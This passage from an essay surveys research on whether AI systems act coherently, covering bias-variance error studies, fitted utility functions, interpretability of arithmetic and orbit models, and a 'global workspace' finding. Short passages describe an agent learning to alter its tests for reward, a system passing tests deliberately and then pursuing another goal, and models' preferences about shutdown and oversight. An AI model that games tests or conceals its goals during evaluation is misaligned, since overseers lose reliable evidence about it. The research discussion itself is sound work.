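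Sohl-Dickstein took the result as a reason to worry less about AI systems that ruthlessly pursue the wrong goal. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, his post about the survey, objected that this assumes only a more coherent agent can harm another. Dodos were probably more coherent than sailors by the raters' standards, but the sailors and their animals wiped them out. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something like this by proposing that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.5, effectiveness rises from 9 to 50.

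### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues later replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the error of the average result, and variance is the spread of the results around that average. Kitchen scales that always read 20 grams too high have a bias, while scales whose readings jump around the true weight have variance. If error means the average squared distance from the correct result, then:

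error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.01. Its total error is 0.05, and its error-incoherence, the share of that error due to variance, is 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2. A better model has a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.003, so its total error is 0.004, which is 12.5 times smaller. But its error-incoherence is 0.003 ÷ 0.004 = 0.75. This is higher even though the better model has less variance, because its squared bias is lower by a larger factor.

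Hägele and colleagues ran the experiments in the summer of 2025, mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), programming problems (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about the models' attitudes to matters such as being shut down. Each model answered each science and exam question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance. Each model also attempted each of the 500 programming problems 30 times.

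They scored these runs by the software tests that each solution passed. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that passes a test in 40 per cent of its runs has a squared bias of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on that test. Its error-incoherence is 0.24 ÷ (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.4. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so it is 0 for a model that never passes and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for one whose pass rate improves from 10 to 90 per cent. A rise in this measure can therefore simply mean that the model has become better at something it used to get wrong every time.

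### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence increased with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every task and for every leading model they tested. Because models reason for longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter ones at the same question. On the science questions, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. They found a similar pattern in the programming problems when they divided the runs by number of actions.

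But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, which companies let users set, accuracy on the science questions improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that length itself does not cause the incoherence. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has gone wrong and is trying one approach after another.

The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped the exam questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. The larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easier groups but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group, because bias fell faster with size than variance did. On the hardest exam questions, error-incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence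 better than size did.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and confirmed that averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E*. For the better model in the example above, averaging four answers would reduce the variance from 0.003 to 0.00075 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.43. Averaging is less useful to an agent that acts in the world, because the agent usually cannot undo an action, such as deleting a customer's database, and try again.

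### A network trained to imitate an optimiser

The researchers also wanted to know whether a network learns what to aim for before it learns to aim reliably. They wrote a simple program that takes fixed-length steps downhill from some point on the side of a four-dimensional bowl. The bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of the program's paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained small transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict the next step from the current position. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

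The larger networks followed the program's path for longer and ended closer to the bottom. Increasing the size reduced bias much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. According to *The Hot Mess of AI*, this suggests that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions reliably.

The variance in this experiment is between different starting points rather than repeated attempts, because the networks always produced their most likely output and two runs from the same point would have been identical. It is also unclear what the bias represents. The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the small networks missed the bottom because they lacked the ability to reach it, and nothing suggests that they were heading for a different point. A misaligned AI system, by contrast,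 could do what its designers want but would do something else. If this is right, the experiment shows how a network gets better at a fixed task but provides little evidence about which goals it would adopt if it could choose among several.

### The name, the difficulty of the questions and superintelligence

The essay mainly objects to the language in *The Hot Mess of AI*, whose original abstract called its measure "incoherence" and said that models become more incoherent as they reason for longer. In everyday English, "incoherent" describes a confused or self-defeating agent. But under the paper's measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, because its answers have no variance. A system far more capable than any human could also be highly incoherent by this measure if nearly all of its few remaining errors came from variance.

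One author replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author added that they had not studied other relevant kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within one attempt are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and its abstract now describes the models' failures, rather than the models, as becoming more incoherent.

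Another commenter pointed out that good players of some games vary their moves on purpose. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is consistent and easy to beat. This is no problem for the published experiments, because the tasks behind the main results all have a correct answer or a defined target. But it limits how far the measure extends to open-ended goals, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can only measure bias where the target is well defined.

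Critics also doubted the link with reasoning length. One commenter thought it trivial, since harder tasks lead to more mistakes, but a mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias, and on a single test a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence. A better objection concerns the comparison between long and short attempts at the same question. Suppose a short argument can make only one answer to a chemistry question look right, while longer arguments can make any of three answers look right. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers whichever model made them, so the pattern would come from the question, not the model. The paper doesn't test any explanation for the pattern, so this one remains possible.

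The paper's most ambitious claim is the prediction in its abstract that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In support, the paper argues that optimisers of a fixed objective are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time according to a rule). The essay replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and companies have built those because training does not pick a system at random. One of the paper's authors accepted the comparison and said the point was that engineers have to work for every property they want. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that consistent goals will be harder to train than good grammar.

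The essay also objects that the paper ignores deception. An AI system might behave well during testing and pursue a different goal afterwards. One of the paper's authors replied that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. But the bias would appear only once the system acted on its goal, and a test that it deliberately passed would show no error of either kind.

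The paper describes one way more capable models could fail consistently. It divides bias into two gaps, the first between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the second between that objective and what the designers intended. Suppose a company rewards a programming agent for passing tests, and the agent learns to alter the tests. As the agent becomes more capable, its variance and the first gap may both shrink towards zero, but the second gap will stay. Hägele and colleagues think the second gap was not meaningful in their own tasks, and they recommend more research on badly specified objectives.

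One commenter defended the experiments as relevant to misalignment. If a very capable system had the wrong goal, it would normally choose the best route to that goal every time, so its failures should resemble each other. Failures that are mostly variance are therefore evidence that a model is not this kind of system, though the commenter called that evidence extremely weak, which seems fair. The authors agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and they softened their blog post. In one heading, they had denied that scale implies "supercoherence", and they now deny only that it implies more coherent errors. The prediction about industrial accidents is still in the revised abstract.

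### Why longer tasks do not settle the question

Models can now complete much longer tasks than they could at the time of these experiments. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* at 16 hours or more, though it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Some critics of the Hot Mess paper think this progress makes the paper's premise absurd, because finishing a long project requires staying on course.

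METR's figure depends on how often a model fails, whereas error-incoherence depends on how similar its failures are. Two models could each succeed in half of their runs on a set of 16-hour tasks, with the first always completing the same half of the tasks and the second having an even chance of completing each task.

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
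| First model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two would have the same success rate at this length even though their failures are completely different. Similarly, one author argued that companies work very hard to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. The critics are still right that long tasks require a kind of coherence. A model that completes 16 hours of programming must keep thousands of actions directed at the same result, and error-incoherence does not capture this because it describes only the errors.

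### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The second line of research examines the preferences models state and does not depend on errors. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two of these at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a program that repeatedly selected the most informative pairs to ask about next.

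They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the choices. In their method each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ gives the probability of falling below a certain point on a bell curve. If the kayak has a mean of 1, ten dollars has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of means and variances reproduces a model's choices well, its preferences do not fit a single ranking.

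The fit improved with capability. Larger models had more definite preferences, and cycles like the one in the money pump became rare. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent of groups. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its possible results, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the networks' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

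A consistent ranking can contain values that nobody intended. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices and calculated from them that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. They also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a certain museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the ranking is related to what models say elsewhere, though it failed to predict many answers.

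### Replications and stronger tests

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed long software logs before the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across these versions.

Two studies from 2026 support the main finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) addressed the objection that models only say what they would prefer. It gave 20 models from ten companies a choice between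 two tasks, such as answering one of two questions from Quora, and then made them do the one they chose. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models, whose preferences were also stronger.

But when Ajayi and Chowdhury (2026) systematically varied the forced choices in *Incoherent Values?*, they found significant inconsistency even in the most capable models. They saw no sign that consistency emerges from capability, although models given time to reason were less inconsistent. This need not contradict the finding about cycles. A model could rank 500 fixed sentences without a cycle and still prefer a week's holiday to $1,000 but $1,000 to a two-week holiday, if the two-week holiday wasn't among the 500.

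Choices about time show a similar weakness. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire about smaller rewards now and larger ones later, then examined more closely where their choices switched. The closer examination showed an extreme and inconsistent bias towards the present, with no stable preference behind it. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely fitted a smooth curve of a kind that also describes people's choices, but they had excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve from that analysis.

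Adding an option can also change how a model chooses between the existing ones. Suppose a model chooses a bond 75 per cent of the time and a share 25 per cent of the time, odds of three to one. If someone adds a second bond that is worse than the first in every way, and the model picks it 10 per cent of the time, the standard theory of such choices predicts 67.5 per cent for the first bond and 22.5 per cent for the share, still three to one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that adding a clearly inferior option routinely changed the odds between the original two. In other respects the models behaved like textbook rational agents, and their attitudes to risk could be interpreted in economic terms.

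Numbers are harder for models to keep consistent than rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a person would pay for various flights, flats and hotels. If the person would pay $200 for one hotel and $150 for another, then $50 should be the payment that makes her indifferent to swapping them. The models' answers departed from this rule by large amounts, and no single utility function could reproduce them. (These were judgments about another person's preferences, so they show a limit on how consistently models use numbers more than a flaw in their own values.)

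Models seem least consistent when the choices concern their own fate. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered eight models trade-offs involving things like shutdown, deletion, human oversight and leisure time, and varied the stakes to see whether the choices changed. They detected no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and found what they count as meaningful coherence in only five. People have written far more about kayaks and carbon taxes than about shutting down AI models, which may be why models' preferences about those topics are more stable, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

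Together, these studies suggest that capable models rank a fixed list of familiar outcomes by preference in a fairly stable order. There is much weaker evidence that they meet the stricter conditions for an expected-utility agent, such as ignoring irrelevant options.

### How both results can be true

Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model fails in the same way each time it attempts a task with a correct answer. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices between outcomes, where there is no correct answer, fit one ranking. A model could be consistent on one measure and inconsistent on the other. For example, a chess player may always prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, yet lose each game through a different blunder. Her preferences would fit a utility function perfectly, but her errors would be mostly variance. Another player might hardly care whether she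 wins but always fall for the same opening trap.

The methods also treat variation differently. When Mazeika and colleagues calculate how accurate their fitted utilities are, they reduce each pair of outcomes to a single winner, so a model that picks the kayak in 60 per cent of its answers counts the same as one that picks it every time. Error-incoherence measures this variation between answers, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other even when both concern the same question. In one example from the Hot Mess paper, Sonnet 4 gave 30 answers to a question about being disconnected and switched between the two options almost every time. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. A ranking based on majorities would still have produced a winner unless the two options were exactly tied.

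Neither method follows a model through a long task to see whether one set of goals explains everything it does. The models in *AI Revealed Preferences* had to carry out what they chose, but each choice was separate from the next. The other 2026 replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used its fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour and reported a gap between the rankings and the behaviour. A model's ranking of outcomes can therefore predict its answers to more questions of the same kind very well but fail to predict what it will work for.

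## Do trained networks contain simple mechanisms or many separate heuristics?

A ranking fitted to a model's answers does not show how the model arrives at them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by working out what computation a trained network's weights perform. Their results bear on claim B, that no compact theory predicts a mind in detail. If training tends to produce general mechanisms, a short theory might cover much of a model's behaviour. If it instead produces thousands of heuristics that each work only in a narrow range of cases, an accurate theory may have to list most of them.

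### Addition by rotation

The best-understood example is a small transformer that can do only modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers that wrap round at 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

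The trained network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. The cosine and sine of an angle fix a point on the circle, and two formulas from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of a sum of angles:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B
```

On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 60°. The number 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

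With 113 numbers on the circle, a neighbour of the right answer scores more than 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The network uses several circles at once to widen the gap. On circle *k*, each number is *k*/113 of a full turn past the one before, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on circle 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 and 112/113 of a turn brings it almost back to the right answer. On circle 35 it lands almost opposite and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5 and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

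Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The network's main processing layer has 512 neurons, which each compute one number. Of these, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle, and replacing them with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the error much larger. When the researchers removed everything except the five circles, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the parts the account left out were slightly harming performance.

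This network has more than 200,000 weights, but a page is enough to explain what they do. Someone who saw only the weights might have thought it was one of the systems Marr described whose simplest description is the system itself. The choice of circles is arbitrary, because it varies with the random weights a network starts from. But there are only 56 distinct circles, so recording which five a network uses takes about 22 bits.

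The same mechanism appears in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures also combines periodic features using the trigonometric formulas. But the task does not fully determine the method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention (a transformer's relevance scores) can learn modular addition with an algorithm that doesn't use these formulas.

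Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits to do much harder tasks. Their result shows that training can produce a mechanism with a compact description, but not how often this happens in a network that must learn thousands of tasks from text.

### Partial rules for ordinary sums

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and they seem to do it less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with between 6 billion and 70 billion weights, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts involved, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different sum and recorded how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, the model they describe in most detail, the parts they identified accounted for 96 per cent of its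 performance. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to produce correct answers.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. For the problem 226 − 68, suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 all fit the first two patterns, but only 158 also fits the third. The correct answer therefore gets the highest score, even though no neuron does the subtraction itself.

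Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into types, counting a neuron as a match if the sums that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the sums its type should cover. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums it covered from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent, and had less effect on other sums. In copies of a model saved throughout training, the heuristics built up gradually, and the researchers saw no sign that a general method preceded or replaced them.

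They also pointed out two limits of the study. People chose which types of heuristic to look for, so the study would have missed any pattern that nobody thought of. The models also read several digits as a single unit (Llama 3 8B reads any number up to 1,000 this way), whereas the column method that children learn works on separate digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the column method.

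In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two pathways working in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which didn't match the pathways they had found.

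The model uses this memorised fact in many contexts. The same internal feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998. The feature is a heuristic because it covers only one pair of final digits, but the model can apply it wherever it needs to add them, which is more organised than the word "bag" suggests.

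### Predicting orbits without gravity

Arithmetic has a standard method that researchers can look for in a trained network. They can run a similar test in physics, because Newton's law of gravitation explains planetary orbits with one short formula. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions, including in solar systems it had never seen.

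The researchers then trained the model a little further, to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor, although a model that already relied on masses and distances should have needed few examples. The researchers also ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For the model's predicted forces in five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, three of which did not include distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

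Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics and applied a different law to each sample. The claim about different laws may read too much into the formulas. This kind of search always returns some formula, even when the predictions follow no law, so the five strange results may describe the model's errors better than its methods.

The model also had little need to discover gravity in training, because the simulated planets did not attract one another and so each moved around its sun in an ellipse. Kepler predicted such orbits from their geometry decades before Newton. A network that fitted ellipses would have a compact mechanism, but a test for forces would not detect it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* cites an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From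 Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up on the foundation model's failure and argues that a transformer's inductive biases, its tendencies to generalise in some ways and not others, influence which kind of world model it learns.

Vafa and colleagues found a clearer alternative mechanism in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained these networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often had pieces of the wrong colour or in the wrong place, but the legal moves on the mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The networks had kept roughly as much information about the position as the original task required. The theory that they distinguish positions by their legal moves would therefore predict many of the errors, even though the networks lack a faithful model of the board.

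### The case against looking for small mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that people should have expected messy results. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up the contributions of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott hold that large AI models are similar complex systems, with vast numbers of parts that each have a weak effect.

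Their central argument is that a leading model is probably too large to be captured by an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary that leaves things out will tend to omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

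They add that interpretability research has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern did not hold in another collection of texts. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind a single task in a model with 70 billion weights, and those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's activity into separate features, after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

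A network's size is weaker evidence against simple mechanisms than it seems. A dictionary may fill twenty volumes, but "the entries are in alphabetical order" exactly describes how to find a word in it. Similarly, most of a language model's weights may store facts and associations that nobody could summarise, while the procedures that use them may be fairly simple. Engineers could replace the modular-addition network's 200,000 weights with a few lines of code, but nobody could have known this from the number of weights.

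Defenders of interpretability also reject the comparison with molecules. In reply to an earlier argument from computational irreducibility, one defender pointed out that people already know what a single artificial neuron does because they designed it. Researchers mostly study features, which can be spread over many neurons, and trace how some features cause others. Other defenders appeal to the life sciences, where combining several strategies has revealed how very complex organisms are organised. Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which he argued that interpretability was beginning to explain the patterns AI models find in DNA and protein data.

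None of these replies removes the worry about unusual cases, because showing that a feature causes a certain behaviour in a thousand prompts doesn't establish what will happen in an unusual one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott allow that networks contain order, but they disagree with the field about which level of description will be simple. They recommend starting with high-level patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, which researchers can then strengthen or suppress.

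### A shared workspace for words

The most striking evidence of order on a larger scale comes from Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly run separately, but a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once, and people can report this information and reason with it.

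To look for something similar in language models, the researchers calculated how a small change in a model's internal activity would affect its chance of producing each word, immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives each word in the vocabulary a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce the word, even if it never does. Only about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at one time. Together they make up what the paper calls the J-space, which accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

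In one prompt, researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model's pattern for it is active in the middle layers. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made the same kind of replacement on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. This produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

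Gurnee and colleagues tested whether any trace of "spider" in the network would have worked as well. They used another method to find each intermediate idea, then split its representation into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. The 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space.

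Many different processes can use the same pattern. In one test, replacing the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" made it give China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. Swaps of this kind succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when done at double strength. Most of the failures involved ideas whose patterns were already weak before the swap, especially numbers.

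Other processes do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the patterns for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that Claude could interact normally without its J-space but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

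Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and found that 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-space in successively later layers, the same order in which a person would work them out on paper. Each step may still depend on dozens of partial rules, as Nikankin and colleagues found in other models. Researchers would then be right to describe a bag of heuristics if they studied only the neurons, and an algorithm if they studied only the intermediate results.

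The theory is far from complete. The method finds only ideas that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network, and 30 per cent of the exchanges failed even in the better models. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure only approximately. They also studied their own company's models, but outsiders can try the method on others. A tutorial called *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, wrote an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions led to changes in the paper before it came out.

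### Do larger models become more orderly?

Nobody has a general measure of order inside networks, so the evidence comes from comparisons made for other purposes. Some of it suggests that larger models are more orderly. Anthropic compared which features were active when Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model read the same paragraph in different languages. Haiku shared more features across languages, particularly between languages with different alphabets. A network that stores the concept "small" once and connects it to English, French and Chinese has a shorter description than one that stores it three times. In the workspace experiments, larger models were also better at keeping an idea active in the J-space while copying out an unrelated sentence.

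Other comparisons show no such trend. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in both the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3. Exchanging intermediate ideas worked no more often in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. A larger model may also develop more shared features and more special cases, since it has room for both. These findings don't show whether a network will give the same answer each time it attempts a task, because a network with a simple mechanism can still give varied answers if its output involves chance.

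### When the mess is in the method

Whether a network seems to contain a simple mechanism can depend on the mathematics used to analyse it. Networks learn modular multiplication about as well as modular addition, but when researchers analysed multiplication networks with the mathematics that had worked for addition, they found activity at every frequency and no recognisable pattern. This suggested that the networks used a different and less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the apparent lack of structure came from the method of analysis.

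On a 7-hour clock, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the clock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

On a 7-hour clock, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁶. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁶ equals 3⁰, which is 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 on a 7-hour clock. Multiplication on the 7-hour clock is therefore addition on a 6-hour clock. When the researchers reordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clean groups. The network was using rotations after all, with the numbers arranged around the circle by exponent.

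The networks had been orderly all along, so the failure to find a mechanism was at least partly due to how researchers searched. Researchers may likewise have missed a mechanism in the 9 per cent of arithmetic neurons that fitted none of the types, and in a planetary model that was tested for Newton's law but not for every other way of predicting an ellipse. But a hidden mechanism may not always exist. Researchers could explain multiplication because they knew which operation the network performed and mathematicians had long ago worked out a suitable way to rearrange the numbers. There is no agreed account of most of the tasks a language model performs, from judging tone to choosing a plan, so nobody knows how to describe the model's activity in a way that would make it look simple, or whether such a description exists.

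## Can an agent's goals be predicted without a full model of its mind?

People attribute goals to each other every day without knowing how the other person's brain works. A pedestrian who sees a driver slow down at a crossing assumes that the driver wants to avoid hitting anyone, and steps into the road. If the same shortcut works for AI systems, researchers could learn a system's goals long before they understand the rest of it. That would count against Claim D, that nobody can predict the goals of advanced agents in advance. But the pedestrian can watch the driver and is familiar with humans. Forecasting the goals of a system that nobody has built yet is harder, and even observing a system's behavior is not enough to identify its goals without further assumptions.

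### Ascribing goals in order to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known account of how to predict an agent without a full model of its mind, starting with *Intentional Systems* (1971). His main example was a chess computer, whose next move one can try to predict in three ways. From the physical stance, one works out what the currents in its circuits will do, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one reads the program and assumes that the machine runs it correctly. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and works out which move would be best. An opponent who has never seen the program has to use the intentional stance, which works well against a good program.

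Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably, and that no further fact inside the system makes the ascription true. On this view, even a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees, although saying so adds little because its design is just as easy to describe. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he responded to the worry that goals would then exist only in the observer's interpretation. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

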